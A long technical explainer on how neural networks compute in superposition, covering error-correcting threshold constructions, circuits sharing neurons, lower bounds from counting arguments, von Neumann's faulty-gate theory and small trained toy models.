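Adler and Shavit also point out that the randomness is in the choice of weights, so whoever builds the network can check each layer and draw new weights if it fails. It is feasible to check all of the roughly 50 million patterns with two active features among 10,000. With 20 active features, there are far too many patterns to check one by one, so the check would have to rely on a property of the weights that guarantees success for all of them.

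For networks that apply a threshold at every gate, Li and colleagues give a formula for how depth affects the required width. A width d greater than a constant times K ln Q is enough, where K is the largest number of features on at once in the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) and Q is the total number of readings across all layers. The constant is 16 for pairwise ANDs with a cutoff halfway between the two answers. With K = 20 and 10,000 gates per layer, a width of about 2,900 is enough for one layer, and about 4,400 is enough for 100 layers.

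The number of layers has little effect on the required width unless the residual stream keeps the results of earlier layers. If each of 100 layers adds 20 active features and the stream keeps them all, the number of active features, K, reaches 2,000, and the required width is a hundred times that for 20 features. The formula is for a network in which every gate has its own threshold unit, so it gives the width needed for storage, not the number of neurons needed for the computation.

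The work by Li and colleagues also suggests a reason to clean the features before combining them. If m = s⁴, recovering every feature with a threshold takes 18·s·ln s dimensions, while computing all pairwise ANDs directly from the noisy readings takes 50·s·ln s, even with the best common cutoff. A unit that computes an AND adds two readings, so its cutoff has to separate the sum of the two weakest active readings from the sum of the strongest active and strongest inactive readings. A cutoff for recovery only has to separate the weakest active reading from the strongest inactive one. The advantage of cleaning first shrinks as m grows relative to s, and disappears in the limit.

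### What the guarantee depends on

Features have to be boolean, as with any threshold. If no other active feature contributes to the total, the staircase would turn a value of 0.3 into 0 and a value of 0.7 into 1. A value of 0.5 would stay at 0.5, but it falls in the middle of the steep part, where the staircase triples any noise in the total. Hänni and colleagues describe the restriction to boolean features as a limitation, and consider it plausible that features that take several values or a continuous range are common in real networks.

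Sparsity has to hold at every level of the circuit, not just at the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists this among the conditions of Theorem 8. The condition rules out repeating the universal AND, because 20 active features produce 190 active pairs, which produce 17,955 active pairs of pairs. It also rules out a plain NOT, since the negation of a rare feature is nearly always on. A circuit can still compute "f and not g", which is on no more often than f.

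The widths in Theorem 8 are asymptotic. With m = 10,000 features, s = 20 of them active, and the constants and logarithms set to 1, the width m^(2/3)·s² is about 186,000, enough to give each feature several neurons of its own. By this formula, superposition needs fewer neurons than features only when m exceeds s⁶, which is 64 million for s = 20 and about 16,000 for s = 5.

Finally, the circuit has to tolerate failure on a small share of inputs. The proof fixes the input first and then draws random weights, so an input chosen without knowledge of the weights is almost certainly handled correctly, even if it was chosen to cause trouble. Once the weights are known, some inputs may still fail.

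Covering every input can require a much wider layer. Li and colleagues show that a layer of threshold units computing pairwise ANDs needs a width of order s·log m for random inputs, but of order s²·log m for a guarantee on all inputs, when m is much larger than any fixed power of s. As with single readouts, the extra width is needed because interference does not cancel on the worst inputs.

An input that fails may produce many wrong outputs at once. In one simulation by Li and colleagues with 1,024 active features, all outputs were correct in every one of 4,096 random draws, although the expected number of wrong outputs per draw was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The total number of features was unrealistically large, about 10¹⁹³, but the cause is general. When one reading is far off, every gate that uses it can fail, so a few very rare draws account for nearly all the expected errors. A correction layer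 shares neurons among many features, so its errors are likely to cluster too.

### A noise filter for sparse autoencoders

Hänni and colleagues draw a practical suggestion from the theory for sparse autoencoders. Many of these estimate how strongly each feature is present by taking a linear reading and passing it through a ReLU. If networks keep every readout error below some ε, the authors argue, the autoencoder should use a function that removes only errors of that size:

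NF_ε(x) = x if |x| > ε, and 0 otherwise.

Unlike a ReLU, the noise filter leaves the readings of active features unchanged. Suppose noise reaches 0.2. A ReLU with a constant of −0.2 turns a reading of 0.1 into 0, but it also turns 0.9 into 0.7. The noise filter with ε = 0.2 also turns 0.1 into 0 but leaves 0.9 as it is. The staircase would turn 0.9 into 1, which is right for a boolean feature but not for one whose true strength is 0.9. The filter therefore suits features with varying strengths, as long as active ones stay above ε, but it does not correct the noise in the readings it lets through.

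Hänni and colleagues cite 2024 results by Rajamanoharan and colleagues and by Taggart as suggestive evidence. In those results, autoencoders with a one-sided version of this filter outperformed those with ordinary ReLUs. This is weak evidence that the language models themselves correct errors, because a function that does not shrink the active features should reconstruct activations better whether or not the model suppresses noise.

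## How can many small circuits share one network despite the noise?

The constructions so far compute logic gates on features that are either on or off. A second family puts many small networks, called circuits, into one large network, with only a few circuits active on any input. These circuits can carry continuous values, which limits noise suppression. A threshold can remove any small error from an inactive circuit, because every correct value there is zero, but it cannot separate the error from a continuous value in an active circuit.

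### Copying circuits into shared neurons

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel set out the idea in *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from October 2024. They start with T circuits, each w neurons wide, that perform unrelated tasks, and a large network d neurons wide. At most s circuits are active on one input, and the rest receive an input of zero. If every circuit had its own neurons, only d/w circuits would fit in the network.

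The post gives the residual stream and the MLP layers separate widths, but the idea is the same if both are d. Each circuit gets a random w-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, much as a feature gets a direction. A layer then works in three steps:

1. It reads each circuit's values from the circuit's subspace and applies the circuit's own input weights.
2. It sends the input for each circuit neuron to about log d neurons of the large network, which act as copies of that neuron.
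3. It averages the copies, applies the circuit's output weights and writes the result back to the subspace.

As in the universal AND, averaging keeps the result nearly right when another active circuit disturbs one of the shared neurons.

The construction also requires every circuit to tolerate some noise. Random noise of some size ε_max, added to the inputs of all the circuit's neurons, must change its later activations only slightly. The least tolerant circuit sets the limit for the whole network. Bushnaq and Mendel assume this tolerance and do not explain how a circuit would achieve it.

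Most of the noise in their calculation arises when the network reads from the residual stream. The subspaces overlap, so an inactive circuit picks up part of the active circuits' values, and a neuron collects such errors from every circuit it serves. Up to the size of the weights and activations, the total is about

√(s·T·w²·log d) / d.

Keeping this below ε_max allows about ε_max²·d²/(s·w²·log d) circuits. The main factor is d²/w², where d² is roughly the number of weights in each layer of the large network and w² is roughly the number in each layer of a circuit, so the limit depends on the number of weights, not the number of neurons. For d = 1,000 and w = 4, d²/w² is 62,500, while only 250 circuits would fit if each had its own neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel doubt that any construction could do much better, because the weights have to specify every circuit. Adler and Shavit's limit for logic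 gates has the same basis.

### The error that the first calculation missed

The calculation was right for one layer but wrong for several. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, June 2025) corrected it. The problem is in the last step, when the layer writes its results back to the residual stream. The first post limits each circuit's error separately, but the nearly T inactive circuits also write their errors there.

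An active circuit's signal leaks into the inactive circuits that share its neurons, and in the next layer the resulting errors leak back into the active circuit as noise. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that, if nothing stops this, errors grow by a factor of about √(Tw/d) per layer, where Tw is the total number of neurons in the circuits and d is the number in the network. The factor is always above 1 because the circuits have more neurons in total than the network. With ten circuit neurons per network neuron, it is about 3.2, and an error of 0.01 passes 0.5 within four layers. Hänni and colleagues had called exponential growth a possibility, and Linsefors and Bushnaq's estimate is based on a mechanism that would produce it.

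The corrected construction uses a deep MLP without a residual stream. Each circuit neuron has R copies, and two circuits may share at most one copy of any given neuron. The assignment of copies changes at random from layer to layer, because circuits that kept the same neighbours would keep exchanging the same errors. Two further assumptions stop the noise from spreading:

- All the neurons of an inactive circuit are at exactly zero.
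- An inactive circuit does not respond to small inputs, so a small error in one layer leaves its neurons at zero in the next.

A network neuron that serves only inactive circuits then outputs zero, so it passes on none of the noise it receives. Noise can pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using, because those neurons have to let that circuit's signal through.

With these assumptions, the typical errors after layer ℓ are about

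- √(s·w/d) for an inactive circuit, and
- √((ℓ − 1)·s·T·w²/d²) for an active circuit, from the second layer on.

The first formula follows from the overlaps between circuits. With d = 1,000, w = 4 and R = 6, the probability that two circuits share neurons is about R²w/d, or 14%. When they do, an active circuit changes the other's readings by a sixth of its own values. The root-mean-square error is therefore about 0.06 for s = 1. It stays at that level at any depth because each layer removes the old error before the overlaps create a new one.

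The error of an active circuit grows only with the square root of the depth, as in the earlier recursion with c = 1 and independent errors. The formula holds only if the circuit itself does not amplify errors. Linsefors and Bushnaq did not list this assumption in the 2025 post, but the follow-up adds it and notes that the original construction already needed it.

The correction leaves the first post's main conclusion almost unchanged. Up to logarithmic factors, about d²/(s·w²) circuits fit if the average error has to stay small, and about d²/(s²·w²) fit if every circuit has to work on every input. A layer can store the values of far more circuits than the network can compute. By Linsefors and Bushnaq's formula, a layer with d = 1,000 could store the values of about nine trillion four-dimensional circuits if only one were active at a time and no later layer had to compute with them.

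A network with a single computing layer doesn't need to suppress errors, since they return to the active circuits only in the second layer. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of dense circuits in a toy version of the universal AND, theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, which protect neurons from irrelevant inputs. Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively expect sparse weights in any deep network that computes in superposition, because a connection that carries signal also carries noise. Linsefors didn't find this sparsity in the one-layer networks she trained. When she added noise to their inputs, to imitate the conditions in a later layer, each circuit came to use only a few neurons. She describes the work as unfinished and thinks the loss she used, squared error, is probably the wrong one for encouraging superposition.

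A network with sparse connections could still have many active neurons. For example, it could suppress noise with pairs of neurons that compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). This function is flat below 0, where both neurons are inactive, and above 1, where both are active. Linsefors and Bushnaq make this point because about 20% of the MLP neurons in the language model GPT-2 are active at a time, far more than in their construction.

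### Circuits that rotate a vector

The theory assumes that inactive circuits don't respond to small inputs, but many useful functions do respond to them. *Rotations in Superposition*, the follow-up to the 2025 post, tests the construction with circuits that each rotate a two-dimensional vector by their own fixed angle at every layer. A plain rotation preserves a vector's length, so an inactive circuit would pass on all its noise.

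The authors therefore give each circuit an on-indicator, a boolean feature α that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. For each component of the vector, the circuit computes

ReLU(rotated component + 2α − 1) − α.

When α is 1, the constant adds 1 to the component, which makes it nonnegative for any vector of length 1 or less. The ReLU then leaves it unchanged, and subtracting α restores the rotated value. When α is 0, the constant is −1, and the ReLU outputs zero for any component that was below 1.

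For example, suppose the circuit rotates by 90° and noise adds 0.1 to the first component of its input:

| Circuit | Correct input | Input with noise | Output | Error after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active (α = 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.7) | 0.1 |
| Inactive (α = 0) | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The correct output of the active circuit is (−0.8, 0.6), so the error has moved to the other component without changing size. Active vectors in this task always have length 1, but (0.7, 0.8) has length 1.06. A better circuit could rescale it to length 1, reducing the error to about 0.075. The vector's direction would still be off by about 4°. The circuit cannot correct this, because the noisy direction of 49° is as valid an input as the true one of 53°.

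The circuit can round away errors only if its values are restricted. The authors note that they could add error-correction layers if they limited the vectors to a discrete set of angles. With 16 allowed angles, 22.5° apart, a layer could in principle remove any error below 11.25°. The rotations would also have to be multiples of 22.5°, since any other rotation would move a correct vector off the allowed angles. The circuit would then carry one of 16 discrete states instead of a continuous value.

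### Keeping the on-indicators clean

The on-indicator itself is boolean, so the circuit can clean it at every layer. It does so with two ReLUs:

new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

(The post's main text prints the two terms in reverse order, which would turn an indicator of 1 into −1, but its appendix has the right order.) The result is 0 for any α up to 0.25 and 1 for any α of 0.75 or more. In between, the function has a slope of 2, so 0.4 becomes 0.3 and 0.6 becomes 0.7.

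A single ReLU, such as ReLU(2α − 1), would remove noise only from indicators that should be 0. It turns 0.05 into 0, but it doubles any error in an indicator that should be 1. An indicator of 0.95 would fall to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 over four layers and then to zero, which would switch off an active circuit. The second ReLU prevents this by making the function flat near 1 as well.

The two indicator neurons take up half of each circuit's width of four. This is wasteful for this task, since the same circuits stay active throughout. The network could instead encode the indicators once and copy them from layer to layer, which the authors expect would work better. They recompute the indicators because they want a general method, and they expect that in a real network, which circuits are active in later layers will depend on what earlier layers have computed.

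The indicators also break the 2025 theory's assumption that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Every circuit uses the same weights for its indicator, so errors from different circuits tend to add up in the same direction. The authors separate out these shared weights and subtract from the corresponding connections in the large network a constant that makes the interference between circuits average zero.

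### Errors in a network of 1,000 neurons

The main experiment uses a network with d = 1,000 and 557 circuits of width 4. The circuits have 2,228 neurons in total, about 2.2 for each neuron of the network. Each circuit neuron has six copies, and 557 is the most circuits that the experiment's method of assigning copies can handle at this size. A counting argument in the 2025 post gives an upper limit of 2,075 circuits, though an assignment that reaches this limit may not exist.

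The authors set all the weights by hand and ran five rotations in sequence. They measured the distance between the correct vector and the one they read out of the network. A distance of 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector, which is zero. They calculated the predicted errors in the table by applying their formula to these sizes.

| Active circuits | Predicted error after rotation 1 | Predicted error after rotation 5 | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit did |
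|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 3 | 0 |

The predictions were good while the errors were small, but too low in the later layers. With one active circuit, the formula gives an error of 0.17 after the fifth rotation, while the measured error was no smaller than guessing would give. In theory, the mean squared error grows by the same amount at each layer, but in the experiment it grew faster and faster.

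### What happens when an indicator switches on by mistake

The formula assumes that neurons serving only inactive circuits stay silent, but at this size many of them don't. Each network neuron serves about 13 circuits, and when one circuit is active, the indicator of an inactive circuit is typically off by 0.06. A neuron adds up the errors of all the circuits it serves, so in the second layer the total is typically off by √13 × 0.06, or about 0.22. A neuron becomes active at 0.25, so by a rough count, one in ten of the neurons that should be silent will become active.

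A neuron that is active by mistake lets noise through, which raises the errors in the next layer and activates more neurons. The authors call this runaway process a "seizure". The measured share of active neurons rose higher than they expected, and they think the failure starts in the indicators of inactive circuits. It eventually reaches the indicators of active circuits, which are exact in the early layers.

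The number of copies determines how many active circuits an indicator can tolerate. With six copies, one active circuit can raise the indicator of an inactive circuit by at most 1/6, or 0.17, which is below the cutoff of 0.25. Two active circuits can raise it to 0.33, above the cutoff, if both share neurons with the inactive circuit. With 557 circuits, a typical pair of active circuits should raise the indicators of about eight inactive circuits this far. More copies would help, but a network of this width can't fit many more without exceeding the limit on shared neurons.

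Wider networks have room for more circuits. In a reply to a comment, one of the authors estimates that the construction works when T·w²/d² is below about 0.004. For d = 1,000 and w = 4, this allows fewer than 250 circuits, no more than would fit with separate neurons, so there is no superposition at that size. The author acknowledges that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition. If the same limit holds at larger widths, which the experiments do not test, a network with 10,000 neurons could run about 25,000 circuits of width 4, ten times as many as with separate neurons.

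### Depth as a cost for continuous values

Even without a seizure, the noise on active values limits how deep a circuit can be. For one active circuit, the squared error grows by about T·w²/d² per layer. When this growth is at its limit of 0.004, the typical error reaches 0.25 after about 16 layers and 0.5 after about 63. Halving the number of circuits doubles the depth at which the error reaches a given size, so a network that carries continuous values has to trade the number of circuits against their depth. Boolean values involve hardly any such trade-off, because a correction layer can reduce the error to its minimum each time.

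The method is general, and the authors stress that more compact and less noisy solutions exist for rotations alone. Their circuits are also fully independent, which may be a poor model of what networks learn. They offer two guesses about how language models can memorise so many facts if independent circuits need so many resources. Many look-ups may be shallow, so errors have few layers to build up in. Others may share a circuit. For example, a model can complete both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" with a single circuit for sequences that end in "Paris". Interference between the two look-ups would be harmless because both lead to the same answer.

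## Is noise suppression strictly necessary?

The case for noise suppression combines three claims of different strength: that suppression is enough to make deep computation in superposition work, that it helps, and that every deep network needs it. Hänni and colleagues proved the first by building error-correction layers that work for circuits of any polynomial depth. The second is easy to support. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that networks can learn negative constants that keep small spurious activations below a threshold, though this only partly compensates for interference.

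The third claim has no proof. Linsefors and Bushnaq write that a network has to reduce or suppress its noise to keep it smaller than the signal, but they calculate the error for their own construction, and a different one could have different errors. As of October 2026, there seems to be no impossibility theorem for deep networks in general. The existing impossibility results are about size or about a single layer.

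### What the impossibility results rule out

Adler and Shavit prove the lower limit on network size by counting functions. Suppose a network must compute m chosen ANDs and output them in a chosen order. Each of the m! possible orders is a different function, and in a fixed architecture only the weights determine which one the network computes. Alice and Bob could therefore agree on a list that pairs every possible message with one of these functions. To send a message, Alice would send the weights for its function. Bob would run the network on every input to identify the function, then look up the message. If most of the functions needed fewer than log₂(m!) bits of weights, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

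For m = 10,000, log₂(m!) is about 118,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 14,800 weights, which fit in a single square matrix for 122 neurons. In general, the weights need at least on the order of m log m bits, which gives the earlier limit of order √(m log m) neurons.

Allowing mistakes hardly changes the limit. To account for them, Adler and Shavit use only functions that differ from one another on more than twice the permitted share of inputs, so Bob can still pick the closest match. If the network may be wrong on 10% of the inputs, 10,000 outputs still require about 92,000 bits. The inputs in this argument are the m patterns that switch on exactly one of the chosen pairs. If they were all the patterns with two active features, a network that always output zero could be right on nearly all of them. The limit does fall to the order of m bits if the network may make some mistakes and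 its outputs may come in any order.

The proof treats the network as an arbitrary, possibly uncomputable, function of its weights and input. The limit it proves therefore holds for every activation function and every arrangement of layers, whether or not the network suppresses noise, so the proof implies nothing about thresholds.

Adler and Shavit do connect the limit to noise in one task, neural permutation, in which the network only has to move each feature to the direction of another. A linear map can do this approximately, leaving noise of order m·log²m/d² at each neuron. Increasing d to order √m·log m can bring this noise below 1/4, where a threshold removes it. Because this width is close to the one from the counting argument, they call the leftover noise "precisely the obstruction" to narrower networks. However, the counting proof doesn't involve noise, so the agreement between the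 two widths is only suggestive evidence that noise sets the limit.

Two other results concern interference, but only within one layer. The lower bound on cross-talk in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows that linear readouts can't avoid interference, but not that the interference builds up across layers.

Li and colleagues prove a limit for layers of threshold units that all read the same activations. By their formula, computing all 50 million pairwise ANDs of 10,000 features, 20 of them active, takes about 2,700 dimensions. For large sizes, they prove that below the width given by the formula, no shared choice of weights and cutoff gets every AND right, even if it is made after seeing the readings. The theorem assumes threshold units, so it cannot show that thresholds are necessary.

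### How Adler and Shavit keep interference harmless

Adler and Shavit's own construction relies on thresholds. It spreads each feature over a random set of on the order of log m neurons. Averaging over these neurons recovers the feature's value with an error of order 1/log m.

To compute an AND, the layer gives the output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and routes both inputs there. Each neuron in the channel computes the AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The network then averages over the channel and writes the result to a new random set of neurons for the next layer. Inputs that feed many different ANDs need different wiring, because their channels would overlap too much.

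Noise enters in two ways. The readings of the inputs are slightly wrong, and two active inputs can also meet by chance at neurons that belong to other channels. Averaging dilutes each of these stray signals to about 1/log m of its size, but the next set of neurons collects many of them. Their total is still small enough that a constant factor of extra width brings it below 1/4. A threshold then removes it, using two ReLUs:

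y = ReLU(x − 1/4), output = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

This is the same function that cleans the on-indicators in *Rotations in Superposition*.

The construction needs the later threshold to remove errors that the first ReLU lets through. Adler and Shavit write that the first ReLU already removes the errors in the input readings, which is true of neurons with no active input. But a neuron with exactly one active input has a total of 1 − 1 = 0, and the ReLU passes anything above zero unchanged, so an error of +0.1 gets through.

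The construction needs a width of order √m·log m, which is within a factor of √(log m) of the lower limit. Adler and Shavit attribute the larger width of m^(2/3) to the construction by Hänni and colleagues, so using layers in sequence does not generally require a width that large. But the smaller width is enough only when the number of active features is small and fixed. For s active features, the required width grows by a further factor of order s·2^s·log m, and for s = 20, s·2^s alone is about 21 million.

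### Circuits built from faulty gates

Proofs of necessity do exist in an older theory with a similar problem. In 1952, John von Neumann studied how to compute reliably with logic gates that sometimes give the wrong output at random. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) describes his solution as encoding the data redundantly and alternating stages that compute with stages that correct errors.

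The simplest correcting gate takes a majority vote among three copies of a bit. If each copy is wrong with probability a, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3a² − 2a³. If the voting gate itself fails with probability q, the result is wrong with probability

q + (1 − 2q)(3a² − 2a³).

With q = 0.05, an error probability of 0.2 falls to 0.14 after one vote, 0.10 after two and 0.075 after three, and eventually settles at about 0.06. With q = 0.2, the same starting probability rises to 0.26, 0.30 and 0.33, and eventually settles at 0.5, where the bit is no better than a coin flip. Repeated voting moves the error probability away from 0.5 when q is below 1/6 and towards 0.5 when q is above it.

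Von Neumann's analysis allowed a failure rate of only about 0.0073 for circuits of three-input majority gates and NAND gates. Later work raised the limit for three-input gates to 1/6 and found a limit of about 0.089 for two-input NAND gates. William Evans and Leonard Schulman found tight limits for gates with any odd number of inputs, such as about 0.23 for five inputs. Above these limits, no formula made of such gates computes reliably (a formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate).

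Below the limit, reliable computation requires more gates by a factor of order log(N/δ), where N is the number of gates in the fault-free circuit and δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong result. For a million gates and a 1% chance of failure, the logarithm is about 18. Von Neumann argued for this factor, and according to Tan and colleagues, Roland Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous.

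Faulty gates need correction because faults destroy information. If a bit passes through 20 gates in a row and each flips it with probability 0.05, the final value is correct only 56% of the time. No later gate can recover the correct bit more reliably from that value alone, because nothing else in the circuit depends on which gates failed.

### Why these theorems do not carry over

Interference can be as large as the effect of a fault, but it is determined by the input, so a later layer can in principle cancel it.

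In a network of linear maps, error can grow with each layer. Suppose that 2,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, 20 of them are on, and every layer has to rearrange the features in a new random order. The simplest layer reads every feature and writes each reading to that feature's new direction. Even with the best linear readouts, the typical error rises from about 0.10 at the start to 0.17, 0.26, 0.39 and 0.56 after the first four layers.

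But each layer's map is a square matrix, which almost always has an inverse. The second layer can therefore undo the first to recover the original activations, and apply both rearrangements in one step. If every later layer does the same, the error stays at about 0.17 at any depth, although no layer suppresses any noise.

The trick fails once the layers are nonlinear, because a ReLU turns all negative values into zero and no later layer can recover them from its output. Still, a proof that suppression is necessary would have to show that nonlinear networks have no other way to cancel errors predictable from the input. The theorems about faulty gates cannot help, because they assume unpredictable errors.

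The literature contains several alternatives to thresholding. Some avoid noise suppression, while others perform it in another form.

### Shallow networks

A network with one computing layer doesn't need to suppress noise. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, this layer even receives noise-free inputs, because they choose how to embed the input and can build each circuit's first set of weights into the embedding. They point out that a trained model could do the same, so an experiment with a single computing layer doesn't test whether networks suppress noise.

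From the second layer on, the weights of inactive circuits act on any noise that reaches them, so the error depends on the total number of circuits, not just the few that are active.

Whether a network needs noise suppression depends on its longest chain of results in which each is computed from the one before. This chain can be much shorter than the network. In a transformer, layer 60 can read something that layer 2 wrote to the residual stream, and the result is then only two computing steps deep. A model with a hundred layers could avoid suppression if all its chains were this short. In the earlier recursion with doubling errors, a chain can safely have at most three steps.

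### Averaging over redundant neurons

Another option is to store each value in several neurons and average them. The average is a linear readout, so its interference cannot fall below the lower bound for all linear readouts. Extra copies also take up neurons that other features or circuits are using.

In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, the two effects cancel exactly. With R copies of each circuit neuron, the probability that two circuits share a neuron is proportional to R², while the squared error from sharing one is proportional to 1/R². For circuits of width 4 in a network with 1,000 neurons:

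| Copies per neuron | Chance that two circuits overlap | Error when they do | Typical error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6% | 1/3 of the signal | 0.063 |
| 6 | 14.4% | 1/6 of the signal | 0.063 |

Averaging over more copies turns a few large errors into many small ones. This helps if a threshold follows, because a cutoff at 0.25 removes an error of 1/6 but not one of 1/3. Without a threshold, the typical error stays the same. Averaging therefore makes suppression easier but does not replace it. A reader of *Rotations in Superposition* suggested averaging several on-indicators to make them more robust, and was told that the network already does this.

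### Memory blocks that never collide

*Block structured computation in superposition* describes a network that has no interference error as long as exactly one circuit is active. The network divides its neurons into blocks as wide as one circuit, for example 1,024 neurons into 128 blocks of 8. Each circuit corresponds to an ordered pair of blocks, such as 5 and 90, so this example allows 128², or 16,384, circuits.

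The input of circuit (5, 90) starts in block 5. The weights from block 5 to block 90 are the circuit's first layer, and the weights from block 90 back to block 5 are its second. The values move back and forth between the two blocks until the circuit finishes. No two circuits use the same weights in any layer, although they all share the same neurons.

The values in block 5 also reach the other 127 blocks through weights that belong to other circuits. To prevent errors there, the network carries an address made up of 128 neurons, one per block, with only the destination block's neuron on. The address adds a very large negative number to the total at every neuron outside that block, so their ReLUs output zero. A second address identifies the source block and supplies the circuit's constants.

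The post reports a test of a similar network with all 16,384 circuits and 1,280 neurons, 256 of them for the two addresses. If each circuit had its own neurons, only 160 circuits of this width would fit. The test covered a single layer, but further layers should work the same way because the output has the same format as the input. Replacing one of the addresses with a 7-bit code would reduce the network to 1,159 neurons.

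This network still suppresses noise, and that noise is as large as the signal. But the address determines in advance which blocks to silence, so the network doesn't have to separate small readings from large ones. Inside the active block, the circuit can use continuous values, and any error in its input passes through as it would in the original circuit.

The address has to be very accurate. If the large negative number is −1,000 and the address neuron for a wrong block has a value of 0.01 instead of 0, the right block receives −10, which may be enough to silence it. A real network would have to compute the address in earlier layers, and if it did so in superposition, it would need to remove the noise from the address before using it.

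The construction does not directly extend to several active circuits. Its author prefers exact solutions because neural networks can greatly magnify small errors, which makes it hard to get concrete numbers for constructions with noise in their intermediate layers. The author instead aims for networks that work perfectly with some probability and fail completely otherwise.

### A few clean dimensions

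A network could also keep its deepest computations out of superposition. For example, it could reserve 100 of its 1,000 dimensions for the 100 features that long chains of computation depend on, and store the other 9,900 features in the remaining 900 dimensions. This would raise the lower bound on the typical overlap between the features in superposition only slightly, from 0.030 to 0.032.

This avoids suppression for the reserved features, but only because they are no longer in superposition. Noise still enters whenever a chain reads one of the other 9,900 features. A threshold at that point would keep the noise out, but without one the error stays in the chain.

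A reader of *Rotations in Superposition* also suggested using extra neurons to record which circuits are active before noise builds up. With one extra neuron per circuit, the experiment would have needed 557 neurons on top of its 1,000. The method needs far fewer extra neurons when a small set of features controls many computations, as the addresses do in the block construction.

### Errors that cost little

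Finally, a network may tolerate some errors, since training minimizes average loss and doesn't require a correct result on every input. The results for threshold units showed that a network needs much less width to be right on typical inputs than on all inputs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows the same gap for linear readouts.

In a deep network, however, errors in one layer affect the next. In the example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, suppose that each layer applies a perfect threshold at 0.5 to every feature and writes the result to new random directions. With 20 features on, about two others cross the threshold by mistake in the first layer. The threshold turns them into full-strength features, which add to the interference in the next layer. By a rough calculation, the number of false features grows to about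 6 after the second layer, 15 after the third and 52 after the fourth.

With 10 features on, the same network is much more stable. Only about 3 inputs in 1,000 produce a false feature in a given layer, and a single false feature adds too little interference to cause many more. About a quarter of inputs would still produce at least one false feature over 100 layers, which may be acceptable if most features have little effect on the output. But the network tolerates only the errors that its thresholds miss, and it still depends on them to suppress the rest of the noise.

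A network without thresholds would have to tolerate all its interference. This could work if errors grew slowly enough, as in the earlier recursion, where independent errors of constant size took 100 layers to reach 0.5. The theory does not rule out such slow growth in real networks, but experiments are needed to determine whether it occurs.

Tolerating rare errors also makes a network easier to attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* points out that negative constants can suppress interference only while its total stays within bounds. An attacker can look for inputs on which the interference adds up instead of cancelling, creating unwanted features that feed into the next layer.

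## Do trained networks learn to suppress interference?

Researchers set the weights of most of the networks described so far by hand, so these networks show that noise suppression is possible but not that training would find it. Small trained networks learn to share neurons among features, and several of them limit the resulting interference. How they do so depends heavily on the loss function. The known examples have only one nonlinear layer, so they cannot show whether a network learns to stop noise from building up with depth.

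### 100 functions and 50 neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much-studied model to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The model has 50 ReLU neurons and has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The inputs enter a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along 100 fixed random directions. The neurons read from the stream and add their results to it. The output for each input is then the dot product of the stream with that input's direction.

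Without superposition, the network could give each neuron one input and ignore the other 50. An ignored input produces an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation. The correct output for an input x was x + ReLU(x). The residual stream was meant to supply x and the neurons ReLU(x). But the 100 directions overlapped by about 0.03, so each output also picked up a little of the other active inputs. The neurons could lower the loss by cancelling this interference, so their full task was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with signs reversed.

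The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero. When they trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without that term, the loss immediately returned to the naive level. Replacing M with a random matrix gave a similar advantage, so the particular embedding did not matter.

The harder task leads to a lower loss because no network of this shape can beat 0.0833 on the plain task, where one input is active at a time. The neurons have no constants, so all 100 outputs grow in proportion to a positive input. The network's responses form a 100 × 100 table, whose rank is at most 50 because everything passes through 50 neurons. The ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any table of rank at most 50 differs from it by a total squared error of at least 50, which is exactly the error from ignoring half the inputs.

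With mixing, the ideal table is the old one plus M, and some of its main axes are stronger than others. A network that reproduces the 50 strongest axes misses the target by a little under 30 instead of 50. Negative inputs add some error because the mixing term is still present for them, and a rough calculation gives a lowest possible loss of about 0.065. By the same calculation, the ideal size of M's entries is between 0.02 and 0.03, depending on whether M is symmetric. This fits the experiments, in which the loss fell until the entries reached about 0.03 and then rose. Bhagat and colleagues also found that the neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 strongest axes.

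The trained network canceled part of the interference, as shown by the strong correlation between its combined weights and M. But the correction was largely linear, and it was possible only because 100 directions in 1,000 dimensions are not in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the network. When they built weights by hand from M alone, the loss was lower than the naive loss but higher than the trained network's.

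### Why the measure of error matters

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the usual squared error. With two of the 100 inputs active on average, the network learned to compute all 100 functions about equally well. Under squared error, the same network still computed only 50 of them.

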